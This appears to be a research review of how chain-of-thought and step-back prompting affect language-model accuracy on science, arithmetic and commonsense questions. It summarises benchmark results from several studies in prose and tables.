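Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if people have a natural, agreed formal system for it, as they do for 12 × 4. A CommonsenseQA question about where on a river an upright cup would catch water has no such system. Some tasks, such as their murder mysteries, fall in between. The formal rule is that the murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity, but deciding whether a suspect had a motive takes ordinary judgement. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score on these mysteries by 17 points.

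Across the knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense datasets, 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset showed a statistically significant gain, using a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests. Of those 59, 26 involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Ten models improved on StrategyQA and six on the mystery collection, both of which were designed with questions that take several steps. Adding worked examples did not change which datasets benefited, and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same average accuracy with four different ways of asking for the steps.

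*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a later review of more than 300 papers, also lists arithmetic, symbolic manipulation, logical deduction and compositional reasoning as tasks that chain-of-thought often improves. It cites Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues for this, so it restates the early findings and adds no new measurements.

### The equals sign

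MMLU mixes subjects, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature of individual questions that would predict the gain from chain-of-thought. They trained a classifier on the words in the questions and the models' replies, but checking for an equals sign worked just as well. Chain-of-thought tended to help when the question or the chain-of-thought reply contained one.

The paper's headline figure is that up to 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from questions of this kind. The share ranges from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. It is 57.6% for GPT-4o and 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The shares are unstable because the total gains are small, between 1.9 and 6.0 points. On MMLU Pro, where the gains are larger, the median share is about 89%.

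The gain per question is more informative. If a fraction f of the questions involve an equals sign, the total gain is

G = f × g₁ + (1 − f) × g₀

where g₁ is the gain on those questions and g₀ the gain on the others. For GPT-4o on MMLU, f is 0.103, and the two terms contribute 2.4 and 1.8 points. So g₁ is about 23 points and g₀ about 2. On MMLU Pro, f is 0.441 and the contributions are 17.1 and 0.6, which makes g₁ about 39 points and g₀ about 1.

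This predicts a large gain in physics and a small one in descriptive biology. If 80% of the questions in a physics test and 10% of those in a biology test involve an equation, the expected gains are about 31 and 5 points, based on GPT-4o's figures from MMLU Pro. The measured gains in the physical sciences fit this. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27.9% to 41.4% in physics, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 40.5% to 64.0% in chemistry.

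The prediction applies to individual questions, and a subject's name is only a rough guide to what kind of questions it contains. A physics question about which way friction acts needs no equation. A biology question about the chance that two carriers have an affected child needs a short calculation, while one about which part of a cell makes most of its energy needs only recall. Llama 3.1 70B's improvement from 93% to 97% on MMLU's medical genetics questions is weak evidence of an exception, because the test has only 100 questions. Sprague and colleagues also found that the questions that improved in such subjects were mathematical.

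The equals sign is a limited guide to where chain-of-thought helps. It counts when it appears in the model's own reply, so it can sort questions only after the model has reasoned about them. Among questions without one, Sprague and colleagues found nothing that predicted a gain. MMLU Pro is also not a neutral test of chain-of-thought. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* that its makers cited the gain from chain-of-thought as a sign that it was a better test than MMLU.

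### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divide solving a symbolic problem into two stages: planning, in which the solver turns the problem into a formal statement, and execution, in which the solver works the statement out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which is 20% more than the actual number, x. The plan is 1.2x = 48, and execution gives x = 40.

To separate the stages, they had models first write a plan, as a Python program for arithmetic or a set of formulas for logic. The model then either answered at once or worked through its plan step by step. In a further condition, an external solver ran the plan. The solver was the Python interpreter for arithmetic and Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, for logic. They compared these conditions with ordinary direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts.

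On many datasets and models, writing a plan and then answering at once captured only a minor part of the gain. Most of it came from working through the steps, especially on arithmetic. The external solver did better still in most settings, even though some models often wrote programs that would not run, which the researchers counted as wrong answers for arithmetic. They conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver, universal because it can also be applied to questions that no solver can process.

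Their accuracy figures for GSM8K-Hard support this. GSM8K-Hard repeats GSM8K's problems with larger numbers, so the plan stays the same and the arithmetic gets harder. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.8% on GSM8K to 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 85.4% to 34.4%. Some of the drop may be because the models saw GSM8K problems in training.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite bottleneck in 2022. They concluded that their models could not translate GSM8K's wording directly into an equation. The models of 2024 were better at planning, and their remaining errors were mostly in execution. Both experiments used grade-school arithmetic, though. A physics problem can require choosing between several laws, so planning may cause more of the errors there.

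Step-back prompting mainly helps a model plan a solution rather than calculate the answer. On the radiation problem from SciBench, GPT-4 wrote the right formula and then miscalculated. A calculator would have prevented that error, but a better statement of the principle would not. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues for handing work to tools when the reasoning is long. It attributes the errors in long chains to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text.

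### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which chain-of-thought makes models perform worse. They adapted six tasks from psychology experiments, which had found that people do these tasks less well when they put their thoughts into words. Chain-of-thought clearly reduced models' accuracy or slowed their learning on three of the six.

In the grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letter can come next. It then judges whether a new string follows the same rules. Half of the new strings do, and the rest have one wrong letter. The test has 4,400 questions from 100 grammars.

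In the face task, the model sees a picture of a person and has to find the same person among five others. All the people in a question match on race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those features does not distinguish them. The 500 questions use generated faces.

In the exceptions task, the model learns which of two labels belongs to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess, and goes through the list until it gets all ten right. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique colour, so the model can remember the label for each colour.

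| Model | Grammar, accuracy without → with steps | Faces, accuracy without → with steps | Exceptions, passes without → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | Not tested |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o plateaued at classifying about eight out of ten vehicles correctly, even though its prompt contained the correct labels throughout. A model gets the same score by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions.

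The most widely quoted figure from this work, a loss of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 of the grammar questions, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. Part of that gap could come from other differences between the models. GPT-4o appears to have scored 62.5% on the same questions with chain-of-thought, so the loss within that one model would still be about 31 points.

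*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with rules that have exceptions in ordinary language. For example, "birds fly" stays true although penguins do not, and models were tested on what follows from such statements. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 points among models that scored above 75% without it. Selecting models for high baseline scores makes some drop likely by chance alone. The effect also varied widely (standard deviation 15.7 points), and two versions of GPT-4o improved by 17.4 and 5.0 points. Much of descriptive biology consists of such statements (mammals bear live young, but the platypus lays eggs), so this is a reason to expect some losses there as well as small gains.

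### The comparison with human deliberation

Liu and colleagues predict that chain-of-thought will hurt performance when thinking in words makes people worse at the task and the limits responsible for this also apply to models. They do not claim that models think as people do. Faces are hard for both people and models to describe in words, but a model with the whole problem in its prompt does not have a person's short memory.

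The other three tasks were ones where they expected the second condition to fail:

- People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such pairs rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with chain-of-thought.
- People judge how far a glass can tilt before it spills better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. Five models showed no significant change.
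- People who deliberate over dozens of briefly shown facts choose worse apartments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with all the facts in its prompt, chose better, rising from 50% to 62% on the hardest choices.

Human difficulty alone therefore correctly predicted harm in only three of the six tasks. The second condition accounts for the other three, but applying it takes judgement. For the contradictions, part of the explanation is that most models scored close to chance without the steps and so had little accuracy to lose, which one learns by running them. The models that scored higher did lose some accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on one set, and Claude 3 Opus from 66.2% to 58.7% on another. Liu, Geng and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks in the 2024 text, but describe the effects as mixed in the published version (2025).

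Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues to check whether psychology had helped them find failures. The tasks Liu and colleagues chose produced significantly more and larger failures. Their 50 results come from six tasks, with many of the same models reused across tasks, so they provide less information than 50 separate tests would. The comparison supports using psychology to choose what to test, but it doesn't show whether models and people fail for the same reason.

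There is some reason to doubt that describing a face affects people and models for the same reason. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a registered replication of the original experiment, with a design fixed in advance. The effect on people was near its original size with the original timing, but only a fraction of that when they described the face straight after the video. Timing cannot matter in this way for the models, which could look at the first picture again while answering. Their loss more likely came from relying on the description they had just written.

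Deliberation also helps both people and models on some tasks. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and found that chain-of-thought helped models avoid the traps. ChatGPT models solved most of the questions even when told to give the shortest possible answer. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that similar meanings among the words interfered with analogy problems for both people and models. They write that it is unclear whether step-by-step thinking helps people and models for similar reasons.

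### Reasoning without formulas

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked more closely at questions that have no formal system and found that the effect of reasoning depends on the kind of question. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, found that longer reasoning helped on questions that depended on social intent but hurt on questions built around naive physics errors, perhaps because the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after reasoning further.

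*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself did some harm. The models often worked backwards from the answer options, trying to justify each one. They were harder to mislead when they reasoned first and then matched the result to the options.

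When a task's output is the reasoning itself, the quality of that reasoning matters as well as the accuracy of the answer. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading to score how much of the experts' reasoning a model reproduced and how coherent its own reasoning was. Giving the model steps written by legal experts had ambiguous results, while asking it to devise its own steps consistently improved the reasoning. The standard prompt already asked for a complete chain of reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of who chooses the steps, not of writing them out.

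## What does step-back prompting add?

Step-back prompting asks for principles as well as written steps, so its contribution is the difference between its results and those of chain-of-thought prompting. Zheng and colleagues tested both prompts in the paper that introduced step-back prompting.

### The two prompts

Zheng and colleagues define a step-back question as one derived from the original question at a higher level of abstraction. For physics and chemistry, the step-back question is always which principles and concepts the problem involves. The first prompt gives the model the role of an expert and includes this question and an example problem with its principles. The model then lists the principles for the new problem.

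The second prompt goes to the model in a separate call. It contains an instruction to work step by step from the principles, an example (a question, its principles and a full solution), and then the new question with the principles from the first call. The templates have room for five examples, but Zheng and colleagues used one because PaLM-2L did no better on physics with more.

In the physics example, the question is how a net charge spreads over a spherical conductor. The principle is Coulomb's law, and the solution is that like charges repel and so spread evenly, unless a charged object nearby disturbs them. In the chemistry example, the question is the mass of chloride in 0.0050 mol of a lead chloride precipitate. The principles are precipitation reactions, molar mass and the limiting reactant. The solution balances the equation, doubles the amount because each unit of lead chloride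 contains two chloride ions, and multiplies by 35.45 g/mol to get 0.355 g.

Step-back prompting has the model ask a more general question, whereas decomposition splits the original question into smaller ones. To find out who employed Steve Jobs in 1990, a model using decomposition would ask whether he had a job that year and, if so, with whom. With step-back prompting, it would ask for his employment history, which also answers the question for any other year. For the gas question, a model using decomposition would ask separately how doubling the temperature and multiplying the volume by eight affect the pressure, while stepping back yields PV = nRT and leaves both calculations to do. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2024) also treats abstraction and decomposition as separate operations, and recommends combining them for questions that need inference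 from several sources.

### Results on physics and chemistry

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on MMLU's high-school physics and chemistry questions. They averaged five runs and had PaLM-2L judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a sample of 100, its judgments agreed with human ratings 97% to 99% of the time. Besides the vanilla and chain-of-thought prompts, they tried "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which came from earlier research on having models write their own prompts.

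| Test and model | Vanilla | One example | Chain-of-thought, zero-shot | Chain-of-thought, one example | "Take a deep breath" | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, PaLM-2L | 66.4% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 65.7% | 73.2% |
| Physics, GPT-4 | 69.4% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Physics, Llama2-70B | 51.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Chemistry, PaLM-2L | 70.9% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
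| Chemistry, GPT-4 | 80.9% | 80.5% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| Chemistry, Llama2-70B | 55.7% | 58.5% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

The 7- and 11-point gains in the paper's abstract are PaLM-2L's improvements over the vanilla prompt. Averaged over all six rows, step-back prompting scored 10.2 points higher than the vanilla prompt but only 4.1 points higher than zero-shot chain-of-thought.

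The benefit of step-back prompting varies greatly by model. GPT-4's physics accuracy was 15.1 points higher with step-back than with vanilla prompting, but "Let's think step by step" alone raised it by 13.5 points. The other 1.6 points amount to two or three questions out of 151. In chemistry, GPT-4 scored 0.3 points higher with step-back than with chain-of-thought, a difference of less than one question out of 203. PaLM-2L's physics accuracy instead fell by 1.4 points with chain-of-thought, and step-back scored 8.2 points above chain-of-thought. Llama2-70B improved with both methods, although one-example chain-of-thought beat step-back in chemistry.

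Zheng and colleagues also compared PaLM-2L's physics answers question by question, with and without step-back prompting. The method corrected 20.5% and turned 11.9% from right to wrong. These percentages fit the accuracies only as shares of all 151 questions, which means 31 answers were corrected and 18 became wrong. The difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The corrections may be due to the principles or to something else in the procedure.

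### Arithmetic and dated facts

On GSM8K, PaLM-2L solved 84.3% of the problems with step-back prompting, about the same as with zero-shot chain-of-thought (84.4%) or one solved example (84.5%). It solved 75.8% with the vanilla prompt and 82.2% with decomposed prompting, which breaks the problem into sub-tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles in grade-school problems are too simple to be worth retrieving. Their step-back example for GSM8K labels its steps "Addition" and "Subtraction", which adds little to the information in the problem.

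Step-back prompting had its largest effect on TimeQA, a set of 5,226 questions about facts tied to a date, such as which school the botanist Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. For that example, the step-back question asks for her education history. A retrieval system looks up passages for both the original and step-back questions, and the model answers with both sets in its prompt.

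PaLM-2L scored 41.5% with the vanilla prompt, 40.8% with chain-of-thought, 57.4% with ordinary retrieval, and 68.7% with retrieval for both the original question and a broader one. Of the 27-point gain reported in the abstract, 15.9 points therefore came from ordinary retrieval and 11.3 from also searching for the broader question. The broader search helped most on the harder half of the questions, raising accuracy from 46.8% to 62.3%, because a page about someone's life is easier to find than a sentence about a few months of it. The gain is weak evidence about physics, where Zheng and colleagues used no retrieval and the model relied on its own memory.

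Zheng and colleagues note that some questions have no useful broader principle to step back to, such as who was president of the United States in 2000, which needs one fact, or what the speed of light is, which is already a first principle.

### The errors that remain

Zheng and colleagues read every physics question that PaLM-2L got wrong with step-back prompting and sorted the errors into five classes:

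- principle errors, where the list from the first call was wrong or incomplete;
- factual errors, where the model misremembered some other fact;
- mathematical errors in a calculation;
- context loss, where the reply drifted away from the question;
- reasoning errors in the intermediate steps.

More than 90% of the errors occurred in the second call, mostly in reasoning and mathematics. At 73.2% accuracy, the model missed about 40 questions, so wrong or incomplete principles caused no more than about four of the misses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that abstraction is easy for models and that reasoning is the bottleneck.

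If PaLM-2L can state the right principles almost whenever it is asked, step-back prompting must work by getting the model to use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. The error analysis cannot confirm this, because it covers only the errors that remained after step-back prompting. Zheng and colleagues did not sort the baseline's mistakes in the same way, so nobody knows how many of the 31 repaired answers had lacked a principle. The baseline's answer to the gas question did not lack one, since it quoted the ideal gas law correctly but still got the pressure wrong.

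### What else changes with the prompt

Besides the principles and the written steps, the step-back procedure adds a worked example and a second call to the model, and either could also raise accuracy.

Two later versions of step-back prompting still ask for a solution "step by step". The prompts in *RAISE* (2025) do so without worked examples, and *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) does so while fitting the whole method into one call. Testing principles instead of chain-of-thought would require the model to list the principles and then answer immediately.

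A subtler problem is that the prompts don't always share a worked example. In chemistry, Zheng and colleagues built the one-example baseline, one-example chain-of-thought and step-back prompts around the same lead chloride question. In physics, the baseline and chain-of-thought prompts contain a calculation of the work needed to move a charge, while the step-back prompt contains the conceptual question about the sphere. Step-back prompting beat one-example chain-of-thought by an average of 2.2 points in chemistry and 7.4 in physics. Chemistry is the better-controlled comparison, although the larger gain in physics may have causes other than the examples.

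Adding an example to a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt can also hurt performance, as it did for PaLM-2L in physics and for GPT-4 in both subjects. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Its 60 tasks require a model to infer hidden quantities from data and then apply a textbook law. In one, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object, works out the room temperature and the cooling rate, and predicts when the object will reach 30°C. GPT-5.2 answered with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, and again with ten examples generated by the same law.

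With examples in the prompt, the share of solutions that derived the answer from a recalled law fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in every subject. The model fitted a pattern instead. In an economics problem about a market with two firms, it found the quantity sold correctly, then estimated the benefit to consumers by interpolating between the two nearest examples. It got 1544.8, but the formula gives 1481.5. In economics, a single example lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 76.4%.

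Jang and colleagues then tried to protect the model's recall. One of their remedies closely resembles step-back prompting, because the model outputs the formula before it receives the examples. In a separate control, they replaced the bare answers with full derivations of other problems from the same subject, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues put in their prompts.

| Subject | No examples | Ten examples, answers only | Formula first, then examples | Ten derivations of other problems |
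|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Stating the formula first recovered about a sixth of the loss in economics and half of it in chemistry. In geoscience the examples helped, but partly by showing which sign to use. In a problem about sediment settling through water, GPT-5.2 recalled the right law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added. Its accuracy on that task rose from 26% to 100% once it had examples to copy the sign from.

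Pattern-fitting is more likely on these tasks than on exam questions, and ten examples is a lot, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MMLU. The effect still shows that a one-example prompt is not a neutral control. A clean test of step-back prompting would compare it with chain-of-thought both with and without examples, using the same example questions each time.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

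Step-back prompting assumes that models fail because they lack the right principle. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea with a procedure they call KRUX. They have DeepSeek-R1 extract "knowledge ingredients" from the reasoning a model wrote about a question. Each ingredient is a self-contained sentence that states a fact, definition or mechanism without referring to the question or its options. They then put these sentences before the question and have a model answer it. Better accuracy would suggest that the model had lacked knowledge, while persistent errors would point to a problem with its reasoning.

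The ingredients came either from the tested model's own reasoning or from DeepSeek-R1's. A manual check of the ingredients from 100 passages found none that leaked part of an answer. The table gives accuracy on GPQA and on LabBench, a benchmark of biology research tasks.

| Model and test | Question alone | With knowledge from its own reasoning | With knowledge from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
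| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 35.3% | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 28.1% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LabBench | 32.4% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LabBench | 33.6% | 34.4% | 42.3% |

Knowledge from the stronger model raised the small models' accuracy by 9 to 15 points, so they did lack something that a list of facts could supply. Giving them their own knowledge made no real difference. This counts against step-back prompting, which has a model prompt itself with its own principles, though the two procedures are not identical. The model's own knowledge included only what it had already written while solving the problem, and a separate request for principles might bring out something it had left unsaid.

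As Li and colleagues acknowledge, DeepSeek-R1's list may help by supplying facts that the smaller model never learned, or by picking out facts that the model knows but fails to recall, and so narrowing the search. Step-back prompting could help only in the second way.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained the small models further on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no science. They extracted ingredients from these models' reasoning and gave them to the original versions. With these ingredients instead of its own, Qwen's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% on GPQA and from 59.0% to 63.7% on MMLU Pro, and Llama's rose from 47.7% to 53.9% on MMLU Pro. The original and further-trained models did about equally well when quizzed directly on these facts, so the original models could already recall most of them but had left them out of their reasoning.

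This is the best evidence for the step-back premise, with an effect of about 3 to 6 points for small models. But the models recalled the facts because of extra training in long reasoning, and Li and colleagues did not try to elicit them with a prompt.

Knowledge seems to matter less on harder questions. Li and colleagues assembled SciReas, a suite of 15,567 questions from ten public benchmarks, and selected 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. Human readers of a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning, and a model acting as judge attributed 91% to it. These results agree with Zheng and colleagues' figure partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. If a model can solve a question by reasoning for longer, it must already have had the knowledge.

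Principles from a human expert, unlike those the model generates itself, can add knowledge that the model lacks. *Mechanisms of Matter (2025)*, a benchmark on hypotheses about how to make materials, compared "let's think step by step" with a prompt in which the researchers wrote out what to consider, such as how a material's structure determines its properties. These guidelines helped smaller models most and made the scores more stable. However, they give the same general advice for every question.

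### Abstraction combined with steps

Later methods keep the preliminary stage but change what the model writes in it. *Forest for the Trees* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced overarching prompting. The model first rewrites the whole problem as an "archetype", a description without the low-level details. It then drafts a strategy that names the relevant concepts but contains no calculations, and finally solves the problem step by step.

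One example is a heat pump that takes heat from outdoors at 7°C and delivers 15,000 J indoors at 27°C. The task is to find the minimum work required. With chain-of-thought, ChatGPT put the Celsius temperatures into a formula that requires absolute temperatures. It calculated 27,857 J, more work than the heat delivered, and then chose 2,000 J as the closest option. With overarching prompting, it described the situation, named the first law of thermodynamics and the efficiency of heat pumps, and chose the right answer, 1,000 J.

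Their experiment also tests step-back prompting with better controls than the original test did. The chain-of-thought, step-back and overarching prompts all included the same two example questions and worked answers, and differed only in the analysis before the answer. The three tests come from MMLU.

| Test and model | Question alone | Chain-of-thought | Step-back | Overarching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
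| College physics, Llama3-70B | 55.9% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| College physics, ChatGPT | 38.8% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| College physics, InstructGPT | 36.1% | 49.0% | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| College chemistry, Llama3-70B | 53.6% | 57.4% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| College chemistry, ChatGPT | 37.8% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| College chemistry, InstructGPT | 43.6% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| Clinical knowledge, Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 77.2% | 74.2% | 82.2% |
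| Clinical knowledge, ChatGPT | 62.5% | 70.6% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| Clinical knowledge, InstructGPT | 69.7% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

Step-back prompting scored 1.2 points below chain-of-thought on average. It was 0.9 points ahead in physics, 0.9 behind in chemistry and 3.6 behind in clinical knowledge, where answers depend more on specific facts than on laws. On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 79.1% with chain-of-thought and 79.0% with step-back, a tie like the one Zheng and colleagues reported.

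Liao and colleagues concede that the setup favours chain-of-thought, because all the worked answers follow its style. Even so, most of step-back prompting's advantage over chain-of-thought disappears when both use the same examples.

Overarching prompting beat step-back and chain-of-thought in eight of the nine rows each, by an average of 3.7 and 2.5 points respectively. The college physics and chemistry tests have only about 100 questions each, so a lead of this size on them is a few questions. Both this result and the 2023 step-back result come from the inventors of the winning method.

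Abstraction can also remove a detail that matters. In one GSM8K problem, Carla is 40% of the way through downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute when a 20-minute computer restart forces her to start over. The archetype mentioned only "a disruption" that caused a delay, so the strategy covered only the remaining 60% of the file, which gives 120 minutes instead of 160. In college physics, Liao and colleagues attributed 15% of the remaining errors to an analysis that was correct but too general to help.

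*Strategic Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines the preliminary stage and the solution in a single prompt. The model lists possible approaches, picks the most efficient, and then follows it step by step. To add up the integers between −26 and 24, for example, it should choose the formula for an arithmetic series, because pairing the numbers off leaves more room for mistakes. The model therefore looks for the method least likely to go wrong, whereas in step-back prompting it looks for the principle that applies.

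They compared their prompt with zero-shot chain-of-thought and step-back on five of their eight datasets. The only science test among them is ARC Challenge.

| Model | Test | Chain-of-thought | Step-back | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | ARC Challenge | 80.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| Llama3-8B | MMLU high-school mathematics | 46.7% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC Challenge | 67.2% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
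| Mistral-7B | MMLU high-school mathematics | 29.8% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

The strategic prompt beat step-back on all of these, but on ARC neither matched plain chain-of-thought for Llama3-8B. The paper gives no step-back figure alongside its headline result, a rise from 52.1% to 73.2% on GSM8K, and the 52.1% baseline is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues' "Llama3-8B" is a version adapted for Chinese, and Sprague and colleagues measured 85.4% for the similar Llama 3.1 8B with plain chain-of-thought.

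Gains from the strategic prompt shrank as Llama 2 models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, and Llama3.1-70B scored 85.19% on high-school mathematics with either prompt. When Wang and colleagues read the outputs, they found that larger models were more likely to name a good strategy unprompted in their ordinary chain-of-thought replies. This may also explain GPT-4's small step-back gains in 2023, since a model that already starts by writing down the relevant law gains little from being told to do so.

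## Which prompt does best on science questions?

On science questions, chain-of-thought prompting usually beats a direct-answer prompt when the model is not a reasoning model. Its lead over a vanilla prompt is much smaller and sometimes absent. Step-back prompting does better than chain-of-thought on some tests and worse on others. The tests range from primary-school science to doctoral chemistry and use different models and baselines, so averaging their gains would mean little.

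### Steps against a direct answer

Meincke and colleagues asked each model GPQA Diamond's 198 questions 25 times with each prompt. "Think step by step" raised average accuracy over the direct-answer prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, though the gain for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant. Other wordings of the chain-of-thought instruction made a negligible difference.

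Another measure counts only the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three non-reasoning models got worse, and Gemini Pro 1.5 lost 17.2 points.

The average can rise while the number of questions answered correctly all 25 times falls, because small error rates add up over 25 attempts. A model that is right 97% of the time on a question has a 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47 probability of getting all 25 attempts right. Suppose, using invented figures, that with a direct-answer prompt a model is always right on 40% of the questions and right 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 52%. If writing out steps lifts the harder questions from 20% to 45% but drops the easy ones from 100% to 97%, average accuracy rises to 66%, while the share of questions with 25 correct answers falls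 from 40% to about 19%. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the steps add variability, which causes errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. The average is the relevant figure for someone who asks a question once, while the stricter count matters more to someone who automates a task and cannot check every reply.

Chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy less for reasoning models than for the others. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini Flash 2.5, whose all-correct count also fell by 13.1 points. Chain-of-thought replies took 20% to 80% longer than direct ones (about 10 to 20 seconds more) for reasoning models, and 35% to 600% longer (about 5 to 15 seconds more) for the other models.

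The gains can be much larger. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 473 multiple-choice questions from US chemistry competitions, 204 from local exams and 269 from national exams. Each question includes a picture, such as a graph, a molecule or a piece of apparatus. With the baseline prompt, the model had to give only the letter of the answer. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it had to work through the question before giving the letter.

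| Model | Local exams, letter only → steps | National exams, letter only → steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.3% → 74.6% | 51.6% → 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% → 46.1% | 39.0% → 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9% → 33.8% | 30.5% → 36.0% |
| GPT-5-nano and o4-mini | Gains of at most 1.1 points | Gains of at most 1.1 points |

Cui and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models benefit most, because small ones cannot build a chain of reasoning and large ones already reason internally. Five models are a small sample for that conclusion. GPT-5-nano and o4-mini are reasoning models, so an instruction to give only the letter does not stop them from reasoning before they reply. The smallest model's score on the local exams rose by 2.4 points when the researchers removed the pictures, so it may have had trouble with them.

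As further evidence, they report that the chain-of-thought prompt made the model more confident. On local questions that the model answered correctly with both prompts, the typical probability of the chosen letter rose from about 73% to 93%. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the written steps usually name the answer before the model picks the letter.

### Steps against a plain question

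Meincke and colleagues found that most replies to their "default" prompt, which was the question alone, already contained a short chain of reasoning. Studies that compare chain-of-thought prompting with a vanilla baseline therefore report smaller gains, because the prompt has less to add.

In SciBench, the oldest of these studies on college-level science, Wang and colleagues gave models textbook problems with and without a chain-of-thought instruction. With the instruction, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 12.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 41.0% to 42.4% for GPT-4-Turbo, but fell from 14.9% to 13.9% for Claude 2 and from 33.8% to 28.5% for GPT-4. The baseline evidently let the models show their working, because one printed baseline reply derives the right formula and then miscalculates.

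Results for single textbooks vary widely. Two of the ten books are called *Quantum Chemistry*. With the chain-of-thought instruction, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 43.6% on one and fell from 26.5% to 14.7% on the other. That is six more correct answers out of 39 and four fewer out of 34, so neither result is strong evidence about quantum chemistry in general.

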